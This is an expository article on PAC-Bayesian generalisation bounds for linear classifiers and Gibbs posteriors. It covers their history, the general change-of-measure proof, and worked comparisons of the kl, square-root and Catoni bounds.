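# PAC-Bayesian bounds for linear classifiers and learning with Gibbs posteriors

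## What the bounds promise and where they came from

A PAC-Bayesian bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that gives an upper limit, computable from the training data, on how often a learned classifier will err on new data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's term for guarantees that hold with high probability over the draw of the training data. "Bayesian" refers to the two probability distributions over classifiers in every such theorem, a prior and a posterior, although neither has to come from Bayesian statistics. Researchers developed the theory in the late 1990s and soon applied it to linear classifiers, for which the quantities in the bounds reduce to short formulas.

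### Examples, risks and linear classifiers

An example is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of numbers called features and y is a label, +1 or −1. The learner receives a training set S of m examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution D. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) illustrates this with the weather, where x records air pressure and cloud cover and y records whether it rained. D allows the same observations to precede rain on one day and sunshine on another. Every guarantee below depends on independence, which Langford stresses is the only assumption in this setting that nobody can verify. It is a fair approximation for rain on well-separated days.

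A classifier h assigns a label to each x. Its true risk R(h) is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a new example (x, y) from D, and its training risk R_S(h) is the fraction of the m training examples that it gets wrong. In Langford's illustration, a classifier that always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 days out of 100. Its training risk is 0.38, but its true risk, which no one can observe directly, could be 0.5.

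A linear classifier h_w labels x with the sign of w·x, where the vector w holds one weight per feature. The points where w·x = 0 form a hyperplane that separates the two labels. The margin of an example (x, y) is its signed distance from that hyperplane, y(w·x)/‖w‖, which is positive when the classifier labels x correctly. Dividing by ‖x‖ as well gives the normalised margin, which lies between −1 and 1. A soft-margin support vector machine (SVM) chooses the w that minimises ‖w‖²/2 plus a constant times the total hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), which is positive for training examples on the wrong side of the hyperplane or too close to it. Replacing the product between feature vectors with a kernel function lets the same method learn curved boundaries.

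### Why training risk misleads

For one classifier that the learner fixed before seeing any data, training risk is an honest estimate. The number of errors on S follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin, and Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

The added term is 0.039 when m = 1000 and δ, the probability that the sample is misleading, is 0.05.

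Learners, however, look at S first and then pick a classifier because its training risk is low. Alquier (2021) explains in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* that the inequality for a fixed h does not cover an h that depends on the data. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the situation to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. Any poor archer has a small chance of hitting the bull's eye, but if there are enough of them, one probably will and may be chosen over a good archer. Similarly, if 1,000 classifiers guess labels by independent coin tosses, the chance that at least one gets all of 10 training examples right is about 62 per cent, although its true risk is still one half.

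A test set avoids the problem. The learner sets some examples aside, chooses h without them, and then applies the fixed-classifier inequality to them. Langford recommends this for reporting results. But the learner can't train on the test examples, and he notes that for some natural combinations of problem and algorithm, leaving them out raises the true risk from 0 to 0.5. A bound that holds on the training set lets the learner train on every example, and it can also provide an objective to minimise.

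### A bound for a countable class

The simplest PAC-Bayesian theorem charges each classifier for how improbable it seemed beforehand. Take a finite or countably infinite list of classifiers, and before seeing S assign each a probability P(h), with the probabilities adding up to 1. McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, noted that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, every h on the list satisfies

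R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

The proof assigns each h a share δP(h) of the total failure probability δ and applies Hoeffding's inequality to h with δP(h) in place of δ. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ). The probability that the inequality fails for at least one h is at most the sum of the shares, which is δ. Because this guarantee covers every h in the list at once, it applies to whichever h the learner picks, however the learner searches the list.

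Suppose P(h) = 2^−20, m = 1000 and δ = 0.05. Then ln(1/P(h)) is about 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.00. Their sum divided by 2m is about 0.0084, and the square root of that, about 0.092, is the term added to the training error. A classifier that errs on 5 per cent of the training examples therefore has a true risk of at most 14.2 per cent, unless S is one of the misleading samples, which occur with probability at most 0.05. The added term would be about 0.039 for a classifier fixed in advance; the rest is due to selecting the classifier from the data. Using four times as many examples halves the added term.

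If P(h) = 2^−20, we can think of h as taking 20 bits to describe in some code fixed beforehand. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, calls ln(1/P(h)) the description length of h. The bound then favours classifiers that are both short to describe and accurate on S, and the guarantee is poor if every classifier that fits well has a long description. Langford proves that for any choice of P, m, δ and number of training errors, there are learning problems on which the exact binomial version of this bound is nearly attained, so a much better bound requires some further fact about the classifiers. In his extreme case, all the classifiers on the list are identical, so selecting among them requires no correction and the fixed-classifier inequality applies.

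### From single classifiers to distributions

Linear classifiers are a problem for this theorem because their weight vectors form a continuum. Any prior with a density, such as a Gaussian, gives each individual w probability zero. Then ln(1/P(h_w)) is infinite and the bound is vacuous, meaning that its limit on the error rate is 1 or more and rules nothing out. Rounding the weights makes the class countable but does not help much. At 32 bits per weight, a linear classifier with 100 weights takes 3,200 bits to describe, and for m = 1000 and δ = 0.05 the added term is 1.05. The last bit of each weight adds as much to the description length as any other bit, although it hardly ever changes a prediction.

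Under a continuous prior, a region of weight vectors can have positive probability, although each single vector has probability zero. With two features, a linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of w, so we can describe each classifier by an angle. Let the prior P be uniform over the circle, and suppose that every direction within some arc of 3.6 degrees classifies S well. The arc has prior probability 0.01. If the learner's posterior Q is uniform over the arc, then KL(Q‖P) is ln 100, or about 4.6. It would be infinite if Q put all its probability on a single direction.

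The general form of that price is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a distribution Q over classifiers,

KL(Q‖P) = the average, over h drawn from Q, of ln( Q(h)/P(h) ),

with densities in place of probabilities when the class is continuous. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if Q puts weight where P has none. For the arc, Q has 100 times the density of P at every point where Q is positive, so the divergence is ln 100. If Q sits entirely on one classifier of positive prior probability, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), the price in the countable bound. McAllester's later theorem for arbitrary Q has KL(Q‖P) in that place, along with a small term that grows with ln m.

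A distribution over classifiers can give a tighter bound than a single classifier even when the class is countable. If 2^10 classifiers, each with prior probability 2^−20, have about the same training risk, a uniform Q over them has a KL divergence of 10 bits from the prior, compared with 20 bits for a Q concentrated on one of them. McAllester gives mixtures of decision trees as a realistic case, since exponentially many prunings of one large tree may fit the data about equally well.

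The theorem bounds R(Q), the average of R(h) over h drawn from Q, in terms of R_S(Q), the same average of the training risk. It therefore doesn't guarantee the risk of any particular classifier. Concentrating Q on a single weight vector doesn't solve this under a continuous prior, because the divergence of Q from the prior is then infinite and the bound is vacuous.

### The Gibbs classifier and the majority vote

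In PAC-Bayesian theory, the prior P is any distribution over classifiers that does not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. The posterior Q is any distribution the learner chooses after seeing them. There are two natural ways to predict with Q.

The Gibbs classifier draws a fresh h from Q for every input and outputs h(x). Its probability of error on a new example is exactly R(Q), so the bounds apply to it directly. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) still defines the field's object of study as a classifier that samples a hypothesis for each data point. The majority vote is deterministic and outputs the label that has more than half of Q's weight.

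When 60 per cent of Q's weight favours +1 on an input, the majority vote always answers +1, while the Gibbs classifier answers +1 with probability 0.6. The vote is therefore right if the true label is +1 and wrong if it is −1, while the Gibbs classifier errs with probability 0.4 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. McAllester expected voting to do better overall, but in 2003 he listed proving a better guarantee for it as an open problem. Extending a guarantee from the Gibbs classifier to a fixed rule, such as the vote or a single h_w, requires a separate argument, known as derandomisation. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) treats the two kinds of classifier separately for this reason.

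The Gibbs posterior has a confusingly similar name. It is one particular distribution,

Q(h) proportional to P(h) · exp(−λ R_S(h)),

and the number λ ≥ 0 is its inverse temperature, a term from statistical physics. At λ = 0 the Gibbs posterior is the prior, and as λ grows its weight gathers on the classifiers with the lowest training risk. "Gibbs classifier" names a way of predicting, which works with any Q, Gaussian ones included. A learner can equally well compute the Gibbs posterior and then take a majority vote under it.

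### A prior that need not be believed

A Bayesian statistician's prior expresses their beliefs before seeing the data. Together with a model of how the data arise, it determines a single posterior through Bayes' rule, and any mistake in the prior or the model carries over to the conclusions. Shawe-Taylor (2021), in *An Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory and PAC-Bayesian Analysis*, contrasts this with PAC-Bayesian bounds, which hold for any prior, any posterior and any distribution of the data. Langford puts "prior" in quotation marks to distinguish the PAC-Bayesian prior from the Bayesian one.

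A bad prior makes the bound looser. If the prior in the worked example had given the chosen classifier 2^−200 instead of 2^−20, the bound would still hold, but the added term would be 0.27 instead of 0.092. The learner should therefore use knowledge of the problem much as a Bayesian would, by putting more prior weight on classifiers that seem likely to fit. McAllester found the approach attractive because the learner can use whatever it knows about the domain, and the guarantee holds even if that knowledge turns out to be wrong. The only firm requirement is that the learner fix the prior before looking at S. Otherwise the proof fails, because the shares δP(h) would depend on the same random sample whose chance errors they are meant to account for.

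### Origins

The first result grew out of David MacKay's conjecture, about Bayesian neural networks, that a model's evidence, the probability it assigned to the training data in advance, is linked to how well it does on new data. *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) established the first formal link. According to *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Shawe-Taylor, 2010), it bounded the true risk using the volume of a sphere that fits inside the version space, the set of parameter values that classify every training example correctly. When labels are free of noise, the evidence is the prior probability of the version space, so room for a large sphere goes with high evidence.

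Their proof used the "luckiness" framework. Classical bounds measure the richness of a class before the data arrive. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that a luckiness bound also depends on how favourable the sample is. The 1997 bound depended on the dimension of the parameter space, which was a drawback for linear classifiers with many features. Luckiness bounds for SVMs used the margin instead.

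McAllester's 1998 paper contained the countable bound and a theorem for continuous classes, in which Q is the prior restricted to some set of classifiers and rescaled, as in the example of the arc. Andrew Barron had proved a guarantee similar to the countable bound in 1991, but it was for the expected risk of the selected classifier and depended on the unknown true risks, so a learner could not compute it from data. McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, removed the restriction on Q and allowed any posterior. In the journal version of the 1998 paper, McAllester (1999) offered his theorems as an alternative to the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers of the form h_w, the VC dimension equals the number of features whichever w the learner picks, whereas the divergence depends on where Q ends up and how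 narrowly it has to concentrate.

In 2001, John Langford and Matthias Seeger tightened the theorem by comparing training and true risk through kl(q, p), the binary divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. Langford and Shawe-Taylor applied the result to the margins of linear classifiers in *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002). Seeger found a much simpler proof the same year and used the bound on Gaussian process classifiers, which are Bayesian relatives of the SVM. Olivier Catoni's monograph, *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), developed a form of the bound with an adjustable constant C, for which the best posterior is the Gibbs posterior with λ = Cm. In 2021, Alquier thought that much of the field was still overlooking the monograph's techniques, and that reviewers were rejecting papers for re-proving known results.

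## How a PAC-Bayesian bound is proved

Most PAC-Bayesian bounds have the same short proof. *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2009) gives this proof for a general measure of the difference between training and true risk, and recovers the known bounds by choosing different measures. The proof doesn't require the classifiers to be linear, but linearity gives simple formulas for KL(Q‖P) and R_S(Q) under Gaussian distributions over weight vectors.

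### The general theorem

Let D(q, p) be a convex function of two numbers between 0 and 1, a training risk q and a true risk p. (It has nothing to do with the distribution D that generates the examples, and in this section it always appears with its two arguments.) Convexity means that the value of the function at an average of several points is at most the average of its values at those points. One example is 2(q − p)². Write E_P and E_Q for averages over classifiers h drawn from the prior and the posterior, and E_S for an average over random draws of the training set. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, every posterior Q satisfies

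D(R_S(Q), R(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(M/δ) ) / m,

where M = E_S E_P[ exp( m D(R_S(h), R(h)) ) ].

The proof starts from the prior. For a given training set, let

Z(S) = E_P[ exp( m D(R_S(h), R(h)) ) ].

This is a single non-negative number, which is large if S is misleading about many of the classifiers that the prior favours. Nobody can compute it without knowing the true risks, but its mean over draws of S is M. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, because otherwise those occasions alone would bring the mean above its actual value. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

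Z(S) ≤ M/δ.

With δ = 0.05, this lets Z(S) be up to 20 times its mean. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, considers this the loosest step of the proof.

### Changing from the prior to the posterior

Z(S) is an average over the prior, but the learner needs a statement about Q. The link between them is an identity that holds for any bounded function φ of the classifier:

ln E_P[e^φ(h)] = E_Q[φ(h)] − KL(Q‖P) + KL(Q‖P_φ).

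Here P_φ is the prior reweighted by e^φ, so that P_φ(h) = P(h) e^φ(h) / E_P[e^φ]. To check the identity, substitute this formula into the definition of KL(Q‖P_φ) and take the logarithm apart. Since a KL divergence is never negative, dropping the last term gives the change-of-measure inequality

E_Q[φ(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^φ(h)],

with equality only when Q = P_φ. Alquier traces the result to Solomon Kullback for finite classes and to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan in general.

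The arc of classifiers from the previous section shows where the KL term comes from. The arc had prior probability 0.01, and Q was uniform over it. For any φ, the arc contributes 0.01 × E_Q[e^φ] to the prior average of e^φ, so E_Q[e^φ] is at most 100 times E_P[e^φ]. Taking logarithms turns the factor of 100 into ln 100, which is KL(Q‖P).

Now take φ(h) = m D(R_S(h), R(h)), for which E_P[e^φ] is Z(S). Jensen's inequality, which is the property of convex functions described above, says that D(R_S(Q), R(Q)) is at most the average of D(R_S(h), R(h)) under Q. Together the three inequalities give

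m D(R_S(Q), R(Q)) ≤ m E_Q[D(R_S(h), R(h))] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln Z(S) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(M/δ),

and dividing by m completes the proof.

The result holds for all posteriors at once because the only probabilistic step is Markov's inequality, applied to Z(S), which does not involve Q. On any training set for which Z(S) ≤ M/δ, the remaining steps hold for every Q. The learner can therefore look at S, try many posteriors and keep the one with the smallest bound, and the confidence level is still 1 − δ. The countable bound achieved this by dividing δ among the classifiers, which is impossible when there is a continuum of them. Alquier describes PAC-Bayesian bounds as an extension of that argument to infinite classes.

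### The kl bound

To use the theorem, we need a bound on M that holds for any distribution of the examples. Because P does not depend on S, we can swap the two averages in M and average over training sets first, with h fixed. For a fixed h, the number of training errors k is binomial with m trials and error probability R(h).

The binary divergence is

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

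It is convex, and it is zero when q = p. If we choose it as D(q, p) and write R for R(h), a training set with k errors contributes

exp( m kl(k/m, R) ) = ( (k/m)/R )^k × ( (1 − k/m)/(1 − R) )^(m−k)

to the average. The probability of getting k errors is (m choose k) R^k (1 − R)^(m−k). When we multiply the two expressions, R cancels, and the sum over k is

ξ(m) = Σ (m choose k) (k/m)^k (1 − k/m)^(m−k), for k = 0, 1, …, m.

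So the average is the same for every classifier with a true risk strictly between 0 and 1, even though those risks are unknown. (A classifier that is always right or always wrong contributes 1, which is less.) M is therefore at most ξ(m), and with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(R_S(Q), R(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(ξ(m)/δ) ) / m.

Each term of ξ(m) is the probability of getting exactly k heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability k/m. None of the m + 1 terms exceeds 1, so ξ(m) is at most m + 1. Most of the terms are much smaller, of order 1/√m, so the sum grows only like √m. Maurer used Stirling's approximation for factorials to show that ξ(m) is at least √m and, for m ≥ 8, at most 2√m. For m = 1000, ξ(m) is about 40.3, compared with 63.2 for 2√m and 1001 for m + 1. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) points out that direct calculation confirms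 the upper limit for smaller m. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses the same inequality to bound the average of the kl over training sets, instead of bounding the kl with high probability.

The bound reached this form in stages after Langford and Seeger's first version of 2001. *PAC-Bayesian Generalisation Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Seeger, 2002) gave a simpler proof based on convex duality, the idea behind the change-of-measure inequality. Langford stated the bound in 2005 with ln((m + 1)/δ) in place of ln(ξ(m)/δ). His proof uses the reciprocal of the probability of the observed number of errors instead of the exponential of the kl. The mean of that reciprocal is m + 1, since each of the m + 1 possible error counts contributes 1. Maurer's version has ln(2√m/δ), which papers such as *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic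 and Deterministic Classifiers* still use.

Maurer's improvement, which he called significant but not spectacular, replaced the ln(2m) in an earlier version of the bound with ln(2√m). With 10,000 examples, a bound that the earlier theorem guaranteed with a failure probability of 1 in 100 now holds with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. He could not say whether the remaining logarithm is necessary. For ordinary classification errors M is at least √m, so any proof by this route includes a term of at least ½ ln m in the numerator. Maurer also constructed a posterior for which every step except Markov's inequality is nearly exact, and concluded that removing the term would require a completely different approach. Some bounds avoid the term, but they multiply KL(Q‖P) by a constant greater than 1, which loosens the bound more than the logarithm does whenever the divergence grows faster than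 ln m.

The kl bound as stated applies to one sample size fixed in advance. If the learner keeps collecting examples and stops when the bound looks good, the guarantee may fail. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) gives a version that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, with an additional term in the numerator.

### The square-root bound

Choosing D(q, p) = 2(q − p)² gives a bound that can be read off directly. Pinsker's inequality states that kl(q, p) ≥ 2(q − p)², so M is again at most ξ(m). Solving the theorem's inequality for R(Q) then gives

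R(Q) ≤ R_S(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(ξ(m)/δ)) / (2m) ).

This is a slightly improved form of the theorem that McAllester published in 2003, which states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ R_S(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln m + 2) / (2m − 1) ).

McAllester's constants come from a cruder estimate of the exponential average. He multiplied the squared difference between training and true risk by 2m − 1 in the exponent. By the Chernoff bound, the difference for a fixed classifier exceeds x with probability at most 2 exp(−2mx²), and he showed that any distribution with such tails gives an exponential average of at most 4m. Markov's inequality and the change of measure then give the term ln(4m/δ), in which he rounded ln 4, about 1.39, up to 2. With 2m in the exponent instead of 2m − 1, the exponential would grow as fast as the tail bound shrinks, and the calculation would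 give no finite bound.

McAllester's original 1999 theorem was even looser. As Alquier states it, the numerator contains (5/2) ln m + 8, where the later version has ln m + 2. McAllester credited Robert Schapire with the idea of using the squared differences directly, which simplified and strengthened the result.

### Computing the bound

The kl bound limits R(Q) only implicitly. If q is the training risk and b is the right-hand side of the bound, the upper limit on R(Q) is the largest p for which kl(q, p) ≤ b. This p has no closed formula, but it is easy to find numerically. As p rises from q towards 1, kl(q, p) rises from zero without limit, so it equals b exactly once. We can find this point by bisection. Seeger recommends Newton's method, which works well here because kl(q, p) is convex in p.

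Suppose m = 1000, R_S(Q) = 0.1, KL(Q‖P) = 20 and δ = 0.05. Then ln(ξ(m)/δ) is about 6.69, and b is (20 + 6.69)/1000, or 0.0267. At p = 0.2, kl(0.1, p) is 0.0367, which is too large, and at p = 0.15 it is 0.0109, which is too small. The midpoint, 0.175, gives 0.0223, so the bound lies between 0.175 and 0.2. A few more bisections give 0.183. Therefore, with probability at least 95 per cent over the draw of the training set, the Gibbs classifier errs on at most 18.3 per cent of new examples.

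The square-root form gives 0.1 + √(0.0267/2), or 0.216. It gives 0.226 with McAllester's 2003 constants and 0.255 with his 1999 constants. The versions of the kl bound differ less, with Maurer's 2√m giving 0.184 and Langford's m + 1 giving 0.189.

The same inequality also gives a lower limit on the true risk, the smallest p with kl(q, p) ≤ b. In this example it is 0.045, and both limits hold together with probability 0.95 because they follow from the same event. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness* uses both limits because it measures unfairness by the difference between a classifier's risks on two groups of people, and bounding a difference requires an upper limit on one risk and a lower limit on the other.

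If the training risk is below 1, the upper limit from the kl bound is also below 1, because kl(q, p) goes to infinity as p approaches 1. The square-root form can give a vacuous limit above 1. The kl bound's advantage here is small in practice, because with two labels any limit above one half is worse than the risk of random guessing.

### Why the kl bound is better at low training risk

With the same m, KL(Q‖P) and δ as in the example, the two forms give the following upper limits on the true risk.

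| Training risk R_S(Q) | kl form | Square-root form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.412 | 0.416 |
| 0.10 | 0.183 | 0.216 |
| 0.01 | 0.052 | 0.126 |
| 0 | 0.026 | 0.116 |

The two forms are almost equal at a training risk of 0.30, but at zero the square-root form is more than four times as large. This is because training risk varies less from sample to sample when the true risk is low. A classifier with a true risk of 53 per cent has a training risk of 50 per cent or less on about 3 in 100 samples of 1000 examples. For a classifier with a true risk of 3 per cent, the same gap of three percentage points means making no errors on 1000 examples, and the chance of that is about 6 in 10^14.

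The binary divergence accounts for how the variance of the error depends on p. When q is close to p, kl(q, p) is approximately (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), where p(1 − p) is the variance of the error on a single example. This variance is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4 and the expression becomes 2(q − p)². The square-root bound uses this largest variance for every classifier, whatever its error rate.

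At zero training risk, kl(0, p) is −ln(1 − p), so the kl bound becomes

R(Q) ≤ 1 − e^(−b) ≤ b = ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(ξ(m)/δ) ) / m.

If the divergence stays the same as m grows, the kl limit shrinks like 1/m, apart from the logarithm, while the square-root limit shrinks like 1/√m. Going from 1000 to 4000 examples lowers the kl limit from 0.026 to 0.0068, but the square-root limit only from 0.116 to 0.058.

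Alquier also gives an explicit formula, due to Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin, that keeps the faster rate:

R(Q) ≤ R_S(Q) + √(2 R_S(Q) b) + 2b.

The term with the square root vanishes when the training risk is zero. At a training risk of 0.01, the formula gives 0.086, better than the square-root bound's 0.126, but in the original example it gives 0.226, worse than 0.216. The formula is useful for seeing how the bound behaves, but inverting the kl gives the smallest valid bound.

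Other choices of D(q, p) are possible, and one that is linear in the training risk leads to Catoni's bound. According to Alquier, researchers have looked for a function that improves on kl, but apparently none gives a smaller bound on average if the ln(2√m) term is ignored.

### What the proof assumes

The proof works for any distribution of the examples, but it requires independent examples, a bounded loss and a prior fixed in advance.

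The number of errors is binomial because the examples are independent. Suppose someone records the weather on 500 days, enters each day twice and treats the result as 1000 examples. The training risk then varies from sample to sample as much as it would with 500 examples, but the formula uses m = 1000. The resulting bound is too small, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake.

The loss for classification errors is always 0 or 1, but Maurer showed that the kl bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1. He replaced each loss value x with a coin toss that gives 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise. This keeps the mean the same but moves the values to the two extremes, which cannot lower the average of a convex function. The exponential average for the original losses is therefore at most ξ(m). A loss between 0 and a known maximum can be divided by that maximum to bring it into this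 range. The hinge loss of a support vector machine has no maximum if the weights and features are unrestricted, and the exponential average may then be infinite. Bounds for such losses need a further assumption about how often large values occur.

The prior has to be fixed in advance so that we can swap the averages over training sets and classifiers. If P could depend on S, it could concentrate on the classifiers whose training risks on S were most misleading, and the mean of Z(S) could be far above ξ(m). A learner can still use some of the data to choose a good prior, as long as it computes the bound on the remaining examples and counts only those in m.

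## Catoni's bound and why it leads to the Gibbs posterior

Catoni's bound follows from the general theorem of the previous section by choosing a D(q, p) that is linear in the training risk q. Unlike the kl bound, it bounds R(Q) by an explicit formula, in which R_S(Q) and KL(Q‖P) appear only as a weighted sum. We can therefore solve exactly for the posterior that minimizes the bound, which is the Gibbs posterior.

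### Deriving the bound

Take a fixed classifier h with true risk R, and let k be the number of errors it makes on the m training examples. Each example contributes a factor of e^−C to e^(−Ck) if h gets it wrong, and a factor of 1 if h gets it right. The mean of this factor is 1 − R + Re^−C. Because the examples are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means:

E_S[e^(−Ck)] = (1 − R(1 − e^−C))^m.

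This is an equality, with no approximation. If we define F(p) = −ln(1 − p(1 − e^−C)), the right-hand side is e^(−mF(R)), so

E_S[exp(mF(R) − Ck)] = 1.

Since k = m R_S(h), the exponent is m times F(R(h)) − C R_S(h). We therefore choose D(q, p) = F(p) − Cq, which is convex. M is then exactly 1 for every prior and every distribution of the examples, and the term ln(M/δ) in the theorem becomes ln(1/δ). Solving the theorem's inequality for R(Q) gives Catoni's bound. For any C > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

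R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−C R_S(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/m)] / (1 − e^−C).

*Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* states the bound in terms of λ = Cm and a function Φ_a with its inverse:

Φ_a(p) = −(1/a) ln(1 − (1 − e^−a)p),

Φ_a^−1(q) = (1 − e^(−aq)) / (1 − e^−a).

With a = C, the bound is

R(Q) ≤ Φ_C^−1( R_S(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ ).

To compute the bound, we add a penalty to the training risk and then apply Φ_C^−1, which raises the result. We need this increase because the proof averages e^(−λR_S(h)) instead of R_S(h), and the exponential gives extra weight to training sets on which h makes few errors. As a result, Φ_C(R) is lower than R. For example, Φ_1(0.2) is about 0.135. Applying the inverse corrects for this difference, which disappears as C goes to 0.

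In the running example, m = 1000, R_S(Q) = 0.1, KL(Q‖P) = 20 and δ = 0.05. With C = 0.66, λ is 660 and the penalty is 22.996/660, or 0.0348. Adding the penalty to R_S(Q) gives 0.1348, and applying Φ_C^−1 to this sum gives a bound of 0.176, compared with 0.183 from the kl bound.

### What the exact moment gains

A simpler version of the proof replaces the exact average with the upper limit from Hoeffding's inequality. Alquier uses this version, from an earlier preprint by Catoni, to introduce the subject:

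R(Q) ≤ R_S(Q) + λ/(8m) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

In the running example, the best λ for this formula is about 429, and the bound is 0.207 instead of 0.176. Like the square-root bound, Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, so it is loose at low training risk. With zero training risk and everything else unchanged, the Hoeffding version gives 0.107, while Catoni's bound gives 0.023 for any large C, because 1 − e^−C is then almost 1. Catoni had earlier used Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance approximately, but found that keeping the exact average made the results simpler and tighter.

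Catoni illustrates the bound with a single classifier that makes errors on 20 per cent of 1000 examples. With λ = 234, the bound shows that its true risk is at most 0.2402 with confidence 0.99. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.248.

In this illustration, Catoni's bound could use the best λ without any correction for choosing it. For one classifier chosen before seeing the data, the bound follows from the inequality R_S(h) ≥ Φ_C(R(h)) − ln(1/δ)/λ. The λ that maximizes the right-hand side depends only on m, δ and the true risk R(h). R(h) is unknown but not random, so the proof can treat this λ as fixed in advance. If the inequality holds for this λ, it holds for all the others too. This argument fails for a posterior, because R(Q) and KL(Q‖P) depend on the training set, and so does the maximizing λ.

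### How it compares with the kl bound

The value of Catoni's bound depends on C. In the running example it is as follows.

| C | λ = Cm | Bound on R(Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.341 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 0.185 |
| 0.66 | 660 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 1000 | 0.183 |
| 2 | 2000 | 0.231 |
| 5 | 5000 | 0.410 |

The kl bound of 0.183 is worse than Catoni's for C between about 0.43 and 1, and better outside that range.

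The two bounds are closely related. For given values of the training risk q and the true risk p, with p ≥ q, we can ask which C makes F(p) − Cq largest. Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives

e^C = p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)).

For this C, 1 − p(1 − e^−C) equals (1 − p)/(1 − q). Substituting both expressions into F(p) − Cq gives

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is kl(q, p). So the smallest of Catoni's bounds over all C is the kl bound without its ln ξ(m) term, a result that Germain and colleagues state as a proposition. In the example it is 0.1762, at C = 0.655.

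*Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (Hellström and Guedj, 2023) shows that this is a case of a general pattern. The best D(q, p) for bounds on the average over training sets is the convex conjugate of the loss's cumulant generating function (the logarithm of the average of e^(t·loss), as a function of t). This conjugate is the result of a maximisation over t, like the one over C, and is within a logarithmic term of the best for PAC-Bayesian bounds. It is kl(q, p) for 0–1 errors and (q − p)²/(2σ²) for losses with Gaussian tails of variance σ².

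Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, proved that no convex D can give a smaller bound through the general theorem than the kl bound without its logarithm. To see why, take any convex D and any q and p. As a function of its first argument, D lies above its tangent line at q. If we replace D by this line in M, we get the average of e^(−Ck) for some C, possibly negative, which we calculated above. The result is

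(ln M)/m ≥ D(q, p) − kl(q, p),

where M is the largest value that the exponential average can take for any true risk. A D that is larger than kl therefore has an M that is larger by at least as much, and the gain cancels out.

This doesn't prove the bound without the logarithm, because the C that attains it depends on R_S(Q) and KL(Q‖P), which are unknown until the data arrive. Langford asked in 2002 whether the logarithm could be removed, and Hellström and Guedj still described the bound without it as unproven in 2023. Foong and colleagues found numerical evidence that in some cases a suitable D, fixed in advance, could come very close to that bound.

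They also showed that a single C can be a poor choice when results vary a lot between training sets. Their counterexample has 30 training examples, δ = 0.1, and two equally likely outcomes: a training risk of 0.3 with a divergence of 1, or a training risk of 0.4 with a divergence of 50. The best C is about 1 for the first outcome and 4.4 for the second. Any value between these gives a larger bound on average than the kl bound does.

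Catoni's bound did very well on more uniform problems. Foong and colleagues generated 80,000 small classification tasks with a single feature and trained a learner to minimise each type of bound on average over them, which also set C. On 1,024 new tasks of the same kind, Catoni's bound was almost identical to the unproven limit. The ordinary kl bound, which has no parameter that such training can adjust, was the loosest of the PAC-Bayesian bounds they compared.

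### Choosing C after seeing the data

For each fixed C, the bound fails on at most a fraction δ of training sets, but it may fail on different training sets for different values of C. If a learner tries many values and keeps the smallest bound, the probability that this bound fails can be well above δ.

The usual remedy is the same union bound used for selecting a classifier from a countable list. The learner fixes a grid of n values before seeing the data and allots each a failure probability of δ/n, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(n/δ). The learner may then use the smallest of the n bounds.

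A grid of ten values of C, doubling from 1/64 to 8, adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the numerator. In the running example, the best value on the grid is C = 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.184. The kl bound needs no grid. It adds ln ξ(m), or 3.7, instead and gives a slightly better value of 0.183. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) describes the kl bound as behaving like a bound with a free parameter that holds for all values of the parameter at once, with an extra term of about (ln √m)/m.

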